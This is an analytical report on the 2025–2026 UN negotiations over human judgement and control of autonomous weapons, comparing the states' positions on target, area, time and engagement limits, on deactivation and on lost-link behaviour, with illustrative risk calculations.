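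The choice between IHL and human rights law makes little difference for a strike on a military radar in open battle, but it matters more when soldiers use force in a policing role. IHL generally allows an attack on an enemy fighter because of that person's status, while human rights law generally permits lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life. Someone applying human rights law would have to ask whether an arrest was possible, which no one can determine from a target profile.

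Participants also disagreed about whether the draft should mention ethics. One measure would place the weapons under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess legal obligations and ethical considerations. Italy and India supported the reference to ethics, and Human Rights Watch wanted to keep it. Israel thought the measure mixed too many concepts. The United Arab Emirates was flexible, as long as ethical considerations did not become additional legal duties. The American delegate suggested that the human assess expected civilian harm instead.

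The chair split the measure in two on 3 September, with the chain of command first and the assessment second. The paragraph lettering that Türkiye's delegate used the next day suggests that this split survived, but neither her statement nor the chair's summary of his revision shows whether the word "ethical" did. Its legal effect would be modest, because a commander may already refuse to launch a lawful attack that seems wrong, and an unspecified duty to consider ethics gives an investigator nothing definite to check. The word matters more to governments that value human judgement in itself, whatever the law requires.

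States paid less attention to how good the judgement has to be, although this may matter more. The American delegate wanted people to weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information available at the time, a standard the expert group had already accepted in 2019. Ukraine's delegate pointed to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which he traced to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Good faith mainly requires honesty, but an honest commander can still fail a reasonableness standard by not asking an obvious question, such as whether the weapon's map of civilian buildings is a year old.

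### Approval in twenty seconds

The clearest reported example of cursory human judgement involves Lavender, Israeli software that is not itself an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. His sources also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

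The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The reporting relies on the accounts of anonymous officers, so it is better evidence of what a nominal review could look like than of how often such reviews occurred.

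Lavender recommends targets but does not launch or guide weapons. Aircrews carried out the strikes with ordinary weapons after a person had approved them. Lavender therefore falls outside the functional definition of an autonomous weapon, and the expert group's characterisation would not cover it either. But it is a useful test of definitions of judgement because a person reportedly approved every target.

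If the account is accurate, the review was nearly useless as a check on the software. Most people such a system wrongly marks as militants would presumably be men too, so confirming that a target is male would catch very few errors. The reviewer also had too little time to weigh the civilian harm, unless someone else had already assessed it.

How much time a person needs to review a target depends on the information available. Twenty seconds may be enough for a commander approving a target that analysts have studied for a week, but too little for someone who has only a name and a recommendation. Besides time, the reviewer needs to know why the software marked this person and who else is likely to be nearby, and must be free to say no.

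Measured against that, the definitions give different answers:

- Article 36's requirements would exclude the review, because the reviewer lacks accurate information about the target and its surroundings.
- The American argument for judgement leads to the same result, since Washington itself used reflexive approval as its example of control without judgement. The directive's text is less helpful, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined.
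- The British phrase "human involvement" covers the review if taken alone. The further British condition, that involvement must amount to meaningful human control, probably does not.
- The European Parliament's 2021 demand is formally met, since a person made the decision to strike, but it also required that person to exercise meaningful control and judgement.
- Israel's proposed test of outcome would not exclude the review if the strike turned out to be lawful.
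- Ireland's text might let the review through, because the reviewer retained the ability to judge. Norway's would not, because the reviewer had to make the judgement.

Several delegations recognised the danger of nominal approval, though they did not mention Gaza. Nigeria asked for control sufficient to allow informed human judgement, and Belgium warned against treating control as a technical or procedural function detached from such judgement. Neither proposed a test that an investigator could apply. The duty under IHL to do everything feasible to verify a target is closer to such a test. A force that has time for a longer review but spends only 20 seconds on each target to get through more of them would find it hard to argue that it did everything feasible.

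The good-faith standard is weaker here, because a reviewer who honestly trusts the software and has no other information may be acting in good faith on everything available at the time. The fault then lies mostly with the officers who designed the procedure and gave the reviewer so little information. A definition that covers only the last person to approve a strike would leave those officers out.

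The crew at the dawn launch approves no individual radar, but it may have spent hours studying the area, the civilian buildings and the signals that could trigger the weapon. Its judgement about the attack could be much better than the reviewer's judgement about a named person. A rule requiring a human decision on every target would forbid the launch but allow the reviewer's 20-second approval, unless it also required the reviewer to know enough to refuse.

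## Context: limits on targets, place, duration and scale

A crew can judge a whole attack beforehand only if it is small enough to study. Most texts on human control therefore refer to the context in which a weapon operates, but the meaning of "context" varies among them.

### Limiting the context or adapting to it

In some texts, people control the context in which a weapon is used by limiting the types of target it may attack, the area it may search, how long it may operate and how many strikes it may make. The ICRC relies heavily on such limits, which its joint project with SIPRI had already counted as a form of control. The US directive also has a clause limiting time and area.

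Other texts treat context as a reason to require more control or less. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" does this, as does the wording the EU adopted in 2025. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations (2026), Denmark's delegate told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that the right level of human involvement "depends heavily on contextual factors". The United Arab Emirates opposed any single model of control for all circumstances.

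The December 2025 rolling text does both. In Box III, its section of prohibitions and requirements, paragraph 6 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph 7 lists limits on the weapon's operation among the ways to ensure it. By September the chair had separated the two ideas more clearly. One paragraph of his draft named factors that shape control, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities, and the next listed practical measures. The British delegate explained that the factors determine how people apply the measures.

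This arrangement is sensible, but the word "appropriate" is a problem. Fighting in a crowded town calls for more control because civilians are close by, but it also makes control harder because the enemy may jam the data link and crews have little time. A government could cite the same battle to justify either a stricter standard or a looser one. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that armed forces could easily invoke operational context to lower the threshold.

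If a crew cannot supervise its weapon in a town, it can limit the search to a shorter time or a few empty blocks, or choose another weapon. The difficulty of supervision changes how the crew exercises control, but does not excuse a lack of control.

Israel's delegate proposed adding "measures implemented prior to use" to the list of contextual factors. Limits planners set beforehand would then help determine how much further control a crew must exercise. This seems reasonable for a weapon confined to empty sea, but less so if fishing boats arrive, because the limit no longer keeps the weapon away from civilians.

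### The limits in three texts

The US directive, the ICRC's proposals and the rolling text of the GGE on LAWS overlap considerably in their limits on area and duration, but much less in their limits on targets and the number of strikes.

| Limit | US directive | ICRC | December 2025 rolling text, Box III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | No general limit; some supervised defensive weapons skip senior approval if they attack only objects | Only military objectives by nature, and never people | Limit the types of target (7B); use only against "military objects" (7E) |
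| Area | The area the commander intended | A limit for every weapon, with no fixed figure | Limit the geographical scope (7B); stay within a "defined perimeter" (7E) |
| Duration | The time the commander intended | A limit for every weapon, with no fixed figure | Limit the duration (7B) |
| Number of engagements | No cap | A limit, as part of the scale of the operation | Limit the number the weapon can undertake autonomously (7B) |
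| Keeping to the limits | The weapon breaks off or prompts the operator if it cannot comply | Supports the draft's rule on changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention (7C) |

The texts set different standards for these limits. The directive refers to the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search of a province satisfies that clause, although the directive separately requires users to follow the law of war. The ICRC and the rolling text refer to effects, so the limits must be tight enough for users to anticipate and control what the weapon will do. A commander would find it harder to meet this standard by writing a larger area into the order.

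The other limits depend on the rolling text's rule on mission parameters, since a limit is of little use if the weapon can widen it. Belgium's delegate noticed a gap in the September version, which let any human authorise a substantial change. An employee of the manufacturer could approve new parameters proposed by the weapon without taking any part in the operation. Belgium wanted only a human operating the system to be able to authorise such changes. Israel objected to requiring any human involvement in them, because software might make lawful changes within limits that people had already set. It proposed prohibiting only changes that would violate IHL.

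The September 2026 elements probably kept general limits on target types, area and duration, but not the reference to the number of engagements, which the chair removed in the text he proposed on 1 September. When he presented a revised draft two days later, he said that one measure was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with a clarification to make it operational, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. He was probably referring to the measure on limits, given where the comment came in his summary, so he seems to have revised that measure rather than removed it.

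Two later statements also suggest that the limits on operations stayed in the text. The United Nations transcript of the last day shows that Türkiye's delegate recorded her reading of the rule on mission parameters shortly before the adoption, so that part of the list was still in the text. Human Rights Watch listed what the final version had lost, including references to design and development, predictability and reliability, but did not mention the limits on operations.

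### Why limits work: an invented example

Imagine a drone that hunts military trucks over farmland and carries several small missiles. Some civilian lorries look like its targets. The expected number of wrongful strikes on them is

q × A × (c + r × T)

where A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours. The letter c stands for the civilian look-alikes in each square kilometre at the start, r for the new ones that arrive in each square kilometre every hour, and q for the chance that the drone misidentifies and strikes any one of them.

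In this example, where all the numbers are invented, q is 0.02, c is 0.05 and r is 0.02. An area of 100 square kilometres has 5 look-alikes at the start, and another 10 arrive over five hours. The drone encounters all 15 and has a 2% chance of striking each one, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is 0.3.

| Area | Time | Look-alikes encountered | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
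| 100 km² | 5 hours | 15 | 0.3 |
| 100 km² | Half an hour | 6 | 0.12 |
| 10 km² | 5 hours | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 km² | Half an hour | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The drone would make about 300 wrongful strikes in a thousand of the largest missions and about 12 in a thousand of the smallest, even though its ability to recognise a truck is the same in both.

Here, limiting the area prevents more wrongful strikes than limiting the time. Cutting the area to a tenth cuts the expected number of wrongful strikes to a tenth, while cutting the time to a tenth cuts it only to two fifths, because the lorries that were already there remain. Even an instantaneous search of the larger area would leave 0.1 expected wrongful strikes. The time limit would matter more in a place with few lorries at dawn and heavy traffic later.

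The calculation assumes that lorries are spread evenly and arrive at a steady rate, and that the drone examines each one once with the same chance of error. It also assumes that the drone can search the whole area in the time allowed and has enough missiles, and that somebody knows c and r. In wartime these values may be little more than guesses, and a commander is more likely to guess correctly for ten square kilometres than for a hundred. The formula addresses distinction, because it counts only attacks on the wrong vehicles. It leaves out civilians standing near a real military truck, so the commander still has to assess proportionality.

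Limiting the search area reduces the number of mistaken strikes per successful strike only if planners use the limit to search where the enemy is concentrated and civilians are few. If military and civilian vehicles are spread evenly, cutting the area to a tenth cuts both mistaken and successful strikes to a tenth, so the ratio stays the same.

The American delegate made a related proposal on 1 September: that people could "adjust" the time or place of an attack, because this is sometimes more useful than shrinking it. Moving the same five-hour search to a district where half as many lorries are present at the start and half as many arrive during the search would halve the expected errors without reducing A or T.

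### What a cap on engagements adds

If the drone performs as expected, capping it at two strikes barely changes the average, because missions with three or more wrongful strikes would be very rare. The cap matters when the estimate of q is badly wrong.

Suppose the enemy starts using a model of lorry that local farmers also drive, and q rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The largest mission would then be expected to produce 7.5 wrongful strikes. A cap of two strikes would stop the drone after its second strike of any kind, and a person would have to review the results before allowing a third. Area and duration limits reduce the opportunities for error, while a cap limits the damage even from errors nobody foresaw.

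Norway's delegate similarly called a limit on engagements before reauthorisation a very practical way to keep outcomes in line with a commander's intent. Nigeria called it a concrete and important safeguard. The ICRC also wanted the reference to this limit restored, and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for it that morning.

Denmark welcomed the deletion but gave no reason. One argument for it is that "scale of operation" already covers the number of engagements. Norway accepted this but replied that the draft also listed target types, duration and geographical scope under the same heading, to give concrete guidance. Listing the number of engagements seems no more redundant than listing duration.

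China objected to more of the list. Its delegate found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only target types. He argued that the main question is whether the use of a weapon meets principles such as distinction, and that forces can meet them in different ways on different battlefields. That is true, but China's proposal would leave out geographical scope (A) and duration (T). Restricting the drone to military trucks does not determine how many similar lorries it will encounter.

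A cap would be a problem in some situations, such as missile defence at sea. A warship's crew cannot know how many missiles an enemy will fire, so a defensive system that stopped after five interceptions could leave them unprotected against a sixth missile. But the December text set no figure, so a navy could choose a high cap for missile defence and an army could choose a low one for attacks over farmland.

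It is harder to decide whether a cap on engagements should apply to each weapon or to the whole operation. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so a cap of one engagement per weapon would have no effect on it, and thirty Harpies launched together could still make thirty strikes. The December wording limits the engagements that lethal autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously", but it does not specify whether weapons launched together share one limit. The cap would have to cover the whole operation to contain an error common to all the weapons.

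### Only military objectives by nature

The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow temporarily. If the bus returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes, the weapon may recognise it correctly and still hit a protected object. Better image recognition would not prevent that mistake, because the bus looks the same in either use. A tank is much less likely to change status.

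The restriction also reduces the number of civilian vehicles that resemble targets, since fewer look like tanks than like trucks. It does not protect civilians near the tank.

The wording changed several times during the negotiations. In December the rolling text referred to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term. The ICRC cites that clause as an earlier version of the restriction it wants. That reading is plausible, but a government could also have read the clause as covering any object that qualifies as a military objective, including the borrowed bus while soldiers are using it. The clause would then have added little to existing law for attacks on objects. The draft report of July 2026 dropped the restriction, and on 1 September the ICRC asked states to restore it with the words "by nature".

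None of the delegations that spoke after the ICRC that afternoon answered this request directly. The closest to a reply is Israel's position on the whole draft, that existing IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. On that view, if the law allows an attack on a truck full of ammunition, it should not matter whether the weapon finds the truck by itself. The American proposal likewise referred to directing effects against "military objectives" and adjusting the types of target, without limiting these to objectives that are military by nature.

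A stronger objection these governments could raise is that the ICRC's rule would expose a force equipped with tanks to autonomous attack, but not an opponent that moved its fighters and rockets in pickup trucks. The rule could also encourage armed groups to use more civilian vehicles, which would put civilians at risk.

However, the ICRC's rule would restrict an army less than this suggests. A commander who has identified a particular pickup truck could still send a guided weapon against it, because the expert group's characterisation does not cover weapons aimed at a target that people have chosen. The rule would only stop the army from using a weapon to find and attack pickup trucks of a certain type by itself, which carries a high risk of hitting civilians.

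### Weapons triggered by people

The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who might die, so a munition triggered by a tank would remain lawful under this rule even if it killed the crew. The ban would cover development as well as use.

For vehicles, c was low in the formula because few civilian lorries resembled military ones. Civilians and soldiers have much the same shape and heat signature, so for people c might be close to the whole civilian population. With an invented density of 50 civilians per square kilometre and a seeker that wrongly strikes one in a thousand of them, a search of ten square kilometres would produce 0.5 expected wrongful strikes, even if nobody else entered the area. That is about 40 times the figure for the smallest truck-hunting mission, although the error rate is 20 times lower.

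Even a seeker that always recognised soldiers would have difficulty identifying those the law protects because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC warns that attacking them could violate the rule against denying quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Limiting the area of operation does not solve this problem, because a soldier can surrender anywhere.

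The ICRC is concerned that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. That concern supports a ban on developing them, because a rule limited to military use would do little once the technology had spread.

Israel's general argument that existing law is enough would apply to this ban too. The best case for an exception is probably a fenced, marked and guarded zone around a military base, where no civilian has any reason to be. A sentry weapon there might rarely strike a civilian by mistake, because there could be almost none who resemble targets. The weapon would still have to recognise a soldier who had dropped his rifle, which a guard watching through a camera could do while deciding whether to fire.

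The ban was not part of the agreed outcome. After the parties' conference in November 2026, the ICRC was still urging states to adopt a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

### A minimum or a set of options

States also disagreed about whether the listed measures should be mandatory. The ICRC regards all of them as required for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying by case. Its delegate noted that Egypt had also opposed making them optional. Bangladesh's delegate complained that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Sri Lanka wanted the core parameters of control to be mandatory baselines rather than choices that depend on operational convenience.

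Canada and Australia think the measures depend on what a force needs in the circumstances to comply with IHL. Australia's delegate said her government could not support wording that required the measures in every case. Finland accepted the list as non-exhaustive examples of possible measures. Israel wanted to introduce the list with "can include, where appropriate" and to replace "including inter alia" with "for example" in the clause on limits.

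These positions confuse whether a list is mandatory with whether it is complete. Under Belgium's proposal, the list would be mandatory but not exhaustive, so commanders would have to apply everything on it and might also need to do more. Denying that existing law requires all of these measures is also different from refusing to require them in a future instrument. Canada and Australia have a good case on existing law, but that does not show that a new rule would be unworkable.

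The American position combines parts of both. The United States considers three measures always necessary, though how much of each a force can do depends on what is feasible: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and steps that limit civilian harm. It considers other measures, such as deactivating the weapon, sometimes unfeasible.

The American wording was stricter in one respect than the draft the ICRC was defending. The draft required that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the ICRC cited this as evidence that the measures were modest. The American delegate replied that, to comply with the law, people must actually limit the effects where the rules on attacks require it, not just be able to. But his proposal made limits on duration and area subordinate to reducing civilian harm, so a commander who expected no civilian harm might not have to set a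 time limit.

If the measures are a minimum, a navy that leaves a torpedo on the seabed to wait for an enemy submarine must set some limit on how long it waits. If they are options, the navy could argue that the type of target and the remote location are enough, and leave the torpedo there indefinitely. The American delegate correctly said that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits" on weapon systems. But shipping routes change, and without an end date, the navy has no fixed point at which it must reconsider the deployment.

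The minimum would be easy to meet in most cases. Because the draft set no maximum area or duration, a ship's missile-defence system could comply with a short range, a narrow target profile and a period of activation that matched the threat. The lack of maximums also makes a mandatory list weaker than its supporters suggest, since even a nine-hour search of a province has a time limit and an area limit. A mandatory list would mainly help investigators, who could fault a commander for setting no limits. If the limits were optional, they would first have to show that the law required one in that particular attack.

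Pakistan's delegate suggested leaving the disagreement unresolved for now: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for doing this. The adopted version may have kept that ambiguity. When Türkiye's delegate listed paragraphs whose use of "must" concerned her government, she did not include the one containing these measures, although she said her list was incomplete.

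## Timing: before launch, at activation or during the attack

Planners set limits on area, duration and targets before launch, and the weapon then keeps to them by itself. Some governments consider this enough control. Others want a person to be able to intervene while the weapon is still searching, because the situation may have changed since the planners studied it.

### Five points of control

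People can influence a strike by a radar-seeking munition at five points, the earliest of them years before launch.

| Point | What a person can do | Who asks for something here |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Fix which signals the seeker recognises; build in a radio receiver or a timer | The US directive, France, Czechia |
| Mission planning | Choose the target profile, area and search period | The Netherlands in its "wider loop", the ICRC, the rolling text |
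| Activation | Check that the plan still fits the situation, then launch or hold | Article 36; the ICRC, which dates the attack from this point |
| Supervision in flight | Watch the munition and the area over a data link | Sri Lanka; the ICRC, where feasible |
| Abort | Call the munition off or disable it | The European Parliament in 2021, China in 2022; the ICRC, where feasible |

Most texts require some form of human judgement or control at several points, so the important difference between them is which points a force may skip. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 1 September 2026, the EU told the expert group that people must retain judgement and control "during the whole life cycle" of the weapon. Read strictly, that includes the weapon's flight. Czechia also refers to the life cycle, but uses it to defend relying on judgements made earlier.

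Delegates usually call the first three points indirect control and the last two direct control. In May 2025 the chair asked whether IHL always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets. Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany thought it did not. Germany added that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target, so its phrase "at all times" probably does not mean someone must watch throughout. France wanted the operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment, and thought some situations would require more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible.

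Austria's delegate said that indirect control is a different quality of control and does not have to come before the engagement. For example, a timer set by the crew at dawn may disarm the munition at eight, while it is still searching. In September 2026 the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, pointed out that forces are likely to take measures both before and during use. It wanted the text to say "and/or" so that nobody would treat the two as alternatives.

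### Where "in the loop" misleads

An older set of labels describes only the end of this sequence. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the weapon strikes by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. If nobody can approve or stop the strike, people are "out of the loop".

A weapon that always waits for approval is not autonomous under the functional definition. "On the loop" covers the last two points in the table, and "out of the loop" covers every weapon that operates without either. The second label applies whether the crew spent a week studying an empty stretch of sea or launched the weapon into a town without looking at a map. The Dutch "wider loop" adds to the confusion because it includes planners who cannot stop the weapon.

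The labels also don't indicate how much time the operator has to intervene. According to Varella, Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it. An operator is "on the loop" whether they have two seconds or ten minutes. A weapon can also change labels during a single flight if it needs approval while the data link works but continues on its own when the link fails.

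### Whether control can end at launch

Israel and Australia accept that people may exercise all the necessary control beforehand, if the circumstances allow it. Canada's delegate said that people could act before or during an attack, depending on the context. Switzerland also accepts measures taken before use, but insists that a prior assessment is not enough unless people also put measures in place to give that assessment a practical effect on the weapon.

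Other governments want a person to be able to intervene later. Mexico said control includes the ability to act when the situation on the ground has changed. Cuba proposed that the text require an "effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation". Sri Lanka went furthest, calling the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would let programming before a mission replace real-time supervision, but its delegate acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts to find a compromise.

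The main attempt to require human judgement after activation was Ireland's proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates by itself, the wider the gap between the human judgement and the use of force, so a single determination becomes "progressively less meaningful". He said that state practice already meets this standard. He also wanted to keep the limit on autonomous engagements because it was one of the few concrete constraints on how long a weapon could operate without a new decision.

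Singapore's delegate objected that an air-defence crew has only seconds to act, and said that the phrase "meaningful human control" seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, but suggested that an autonomous weapon's onboard software still could.

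Finland is right that "throughout" is too strong if it includes the last second of a munition's dive. Its point about software is less reassuring, because software can abort an attack only for reasons that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect. For example, a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot detect that a clinic has opened next to the target.

Ireland's phrase "capacity to give effect" adds little to the limits that planners already impose if a boundary set before launch is enough to satisfy it, but it rules out every weapon that operates beyond radio contact if people must be able to send a command. Norway's reading falls between the two, requiring that people be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one. Norway's delegate accepted that a determination before activation can sometimes be enough, but she read the duty of constant care in Article 57 of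 Additional Protocol I as requiring reassessment when circumstances change.

Türkiye asked on the Tuesday for the text to state again that control does not imply "constant direct human control", and repeated the point in its statement before the adoption, as the United Nations transcript shows. This statement does not contradict Ireland's proposal, which contained the same disclaimer. An officer who can switch off a gun is not directing it constantly. Türkiye's statement is also one government's understanding of the text, and other governments can read more into it.

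### How a judgement decays

The information behind a judgement gets less accurate and less relevant with time, as Article 36 pointed out in 2016. People and objects enter or leave the area, and the commander's own intentions may change. At the dawn launch, several things could go wrong by noon:

- A family fleeing the fighting stops beside the radar, so the expected civilian harm rises.
- Soldiers return a borrowed building or vehicle to civilian use, so it is no longer a military objective.
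- The radar's crew surrenders while the radar is still transmitting.
- Another unit destroys the missiles that the radar was guiding, so attacking it offers less military advantage.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that changes serious enough to require a new assessment occur at random, on average once every M hours. The chance that none has occurred t hours after the crew's information was gathered is

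e^(−t/M)

If M is 20 hours and the crew launches at 6:00 using images from 4:00, the images are eight hours old at noon. The chance that the assessment still holds is then about 67%. The table uses invented values of M for three places to show how old the images can be before the chance of a serious change reaches 10%.

| Place | Average time between serious changes (M) | Age of information at a 10% chance of change |
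|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 200 hours | About 21 hours |
| Farmland | 20 hours | About 2 hours |
| Town | 2 hours | About 13 minutes |

A short time window can replace supervision. Suppose a crew using a munition over farmland wants to avoid relying on information more than two hours old. If it cannot watch the munition, it can end the search before its information reaches that age, but it has to give up the rest of the search. With a data link, it can check new images every two hours and let the search continue.

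The time limit runs from when someone gathers the information, not from launch. If the images were taken at four o'clock, the crew over farmland has used up its two hours by six. A rule that limits only the length of the search would not count the time between gathering the information and launching.

Real changes do not happen at a steady rate. For example, markets open in the morning, and an attack may make people flee towards the next target. Not every change makes a strike unlawful, so the model measures how often a crew would need to reconsider a strike, rather than how often the crew would break the law.

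A short window also gives little protection to a soldier who surrenders, because surrendering can take only seconds. Someone has to be watching, or the weapon has to be limited to targets that cannot surrender, such as incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch took a stricter position in the May 2025 consultation, arguing that people should exercise control at the time of the attack and not long before, since they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a rapidly changing environment. In the model, this means keeping t close to zero.

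### A gun that has seconds and a munition that has hours

If, for example, a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. A close-in defence gun that can hit the missile only within the last 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to do so. An officer might use the first 45 seconds to check whether the object could be a friendly aircraft, but can do almost nothing in the last five.

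People therefore exercise most of their control before the attack. Engineers test the gun against different missiles, and the crew sets the sector it covers and the speed above which it treats an object as a threat. The captain switches on the automatic mode when an attack is likely and switches it off before the ship's helicopter returns. The captain's judgement has little time to go out of date, because the gun has a short range and the crew can keep watching the area on radar.

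Singapore's objection is correct for each burst of fire. It is stronger when several missiles arrive together because, as Czechia's delegate noted, a system may then need to make many engagements in a very short time. But the officer can switch the gun off between attacks, so the crew can still act during the operation as a whole. The air-defence example is a good reason not to require intervention in every engagement, but it does not justify dropping the requirement for weapons that operate for hours.

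Suppose a munition searches for radars for nine hours, beyond radio contact. Nobody can supervise it or abort the attack after launch, so the crew can exercise control only through planning and the decision to launch. If the crew's information is two hours old at launch, it is 11 hours old when the search ends. At the same invented rate for farmland, the chance that the assessment still holds by then is about 58%. Over open sea, it is about 95%.

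On Norway's reading, the crew over farmland can foresee before launch that circumstances may well change during the search and require a new judgement it will be unable to make. It should therefore shorten the search or use a weapon it can call back. The same munition might be acceptable over open sea, where a new judgement is much less likely to be needed. Sri Lanka's demand for real-time control would rule out the launch in both places, while Israel's test of outcome would allow it in both if every strike complied with IHL.

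The gun gives its crew less time to react than the munition would, but more control. Control depends on how much the situation can change after people assess it, and on whether they can intervene if it does.

### Deactivation and self-destruction

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can contact could meet this requirement with a timer that deactivates it.

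The United States and China both proposed replacements in September 2026.

| Text | What ends the weapon's operation | Could it prevent a noon strike beside a newly opened clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Timely deactivation, a self-acting mechanism, or both | Only if the force keeps a working link, or the timer happens to run out first |
| American proposal | Deactivation or neutralisation, where feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Not under this clause, because hunting radars is still a military purpose |
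| Chinese proposal | Deactivation and self-destruction capabilities that developers include "as needed" | Only if the developer thought a way to abort was necessary |

The American delegate took his wording from the CCW's amended protocol on mines. The wording suits a mine that guards a position, because the mine has no purpose once the troops leave, but it fits a searching munition less well, since that munition has a purpose as long as another radar might appear.

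In response to Ireland's concern, the United States offered a separate measure under which people would take steps, to the extent feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise monitor and intervene. This is closer to a continuing ability to act than American opposition to a control standard might suggest. How much the measure requires depends on when a force has to consider feasibility. If it does so only after launch, it can make intervention unfeasible by buying munitions without a radio receiver. Requiring it to consider feasibility when choosing or designing the weapon would make it explain why it left the receiver out.

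China's proposal is considerably weaker than its 2022 paper, which required people to be able to suspend any weapon it classed as acceptable at any time. China's delegate explained that capabilities are limited, and that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation is a reasonable safeguard for a small drone, but the proposal's phrase "as needed" would let a developer leave it out.

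Human Rights Watch wanted to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and the United Arab Emirates called timely deactivation an important operational guarantee. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair did not say he had deleted this measure when he presented his revised draft on 3 September. It probably remained in some form, although delegations could still have changed the wording before adoption.

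### When the weapon changes its own mission

The December draft barred significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention, expressly including changes made "through real-time machine learning". For example, a seeker might change its criteria for a hostile signal during flight and begin to treat a civilian weather radar as a target. It would still be within its area and time limit, but it would no longer be carrying out the mission the crew assessed.

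A rule about "mission" parameters might not have covered that example, because the change concerns the target. By September delegates were discussing a version that also covered target parameters. Italy's delegate valued the clause because it would limit systems that learn by themselves after activation and could change what people had entered.

Delegations also debated how large a change must be before a human has to authorise it. The September draft used "substantially", and New Zealand proposed "materially" to cover small changes that still affect the outcome. For example, moving a boundary by 200 metres is a small change, but it is material if the new strip contains a clinic. The chair used "material" throughout his revised draft because he thought "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

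The earlier text had applied the rule only "while active in an operational context". The chair removed those words because a weapon that changes its own parameters is a problem at any time, and Germany and Denmark agreed. Türkiye wanted them back. Its delegate said weapons need some autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their missions when an enemy jams communications or launches a cyberattack. As an alternative, she proposed letting a human authorise either the modification or the later use of the modified weapon.

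This alternative works well between missions, when a commander can review changed software before the next launch. It does not help during a flight without communications, because nobody can authorise the change or the continued use.

Türkiye's delegate gave a better answer in the country's final statement, understanding the adopted clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human had already authorised. Planners could, for instance, approve a second search area in case jamming blocks the first. Moving there would not change the weapon's mission, and the crew could assess both areas before launch. The risk is that planners could authorise parameters so broad that no change would fall outside them.

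China had a different objection. It feared that the clause might lead to constant human control over the whole process. The clause would have that effect only if weapons often needed to make material changes that nobody had foreseen, and weapons that often make such changes are hard to assess before launch.

### When the link fails

A designer has to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can return, land, disarm itself, continue to the target the operator chose, or look for another. Each choice leaves a different amount of human judgement in the attack, even though the operator has done the same thing up to that moment.

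In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link as a drone nears its target. By 2025 Ukrainian forces were using drones with terminal autonomy, which means the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even without a signal. By March 2026 combatants had also used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf.

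This kind of terminal autonomy is limited. A person has chosen the specific vehicle, so the attack falls outside the expert group's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. The situation also has only seconds to change after the pilot's decision, although a child could still run into the road in that time and the pilot could no longer turn the drone away.

By contrast, a drone that loses its link and starts looking for any vehicle of the same type selects its own target, perhaps in a place the pilot never saw. The two drones may use the same camera and much of the same software, so an inspector could not easily tell them apart from the outside. For a rule on control, the instructions for a lost link may matter more than whether the weapon normally has an operator.

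Jamming does not determine which rule a government will support. Türkiye cited jamming to argue for looser wording on changes to the mission. Ukraine, which faces some of the heaviest jamming of any CCW party, told the expert group that the draft paragraphs on control were in good shape and that it mainly wanted to support the existing text.

Ukraine's delegate also defended one of the practical measures by saying it had parallels going back to the Hague Conventions of 1907. The machine transcript does not make clear which measure he meant. The 1907 convention on submarine mines contains a rule that closely fits the problem of a lost link. It prohibits laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

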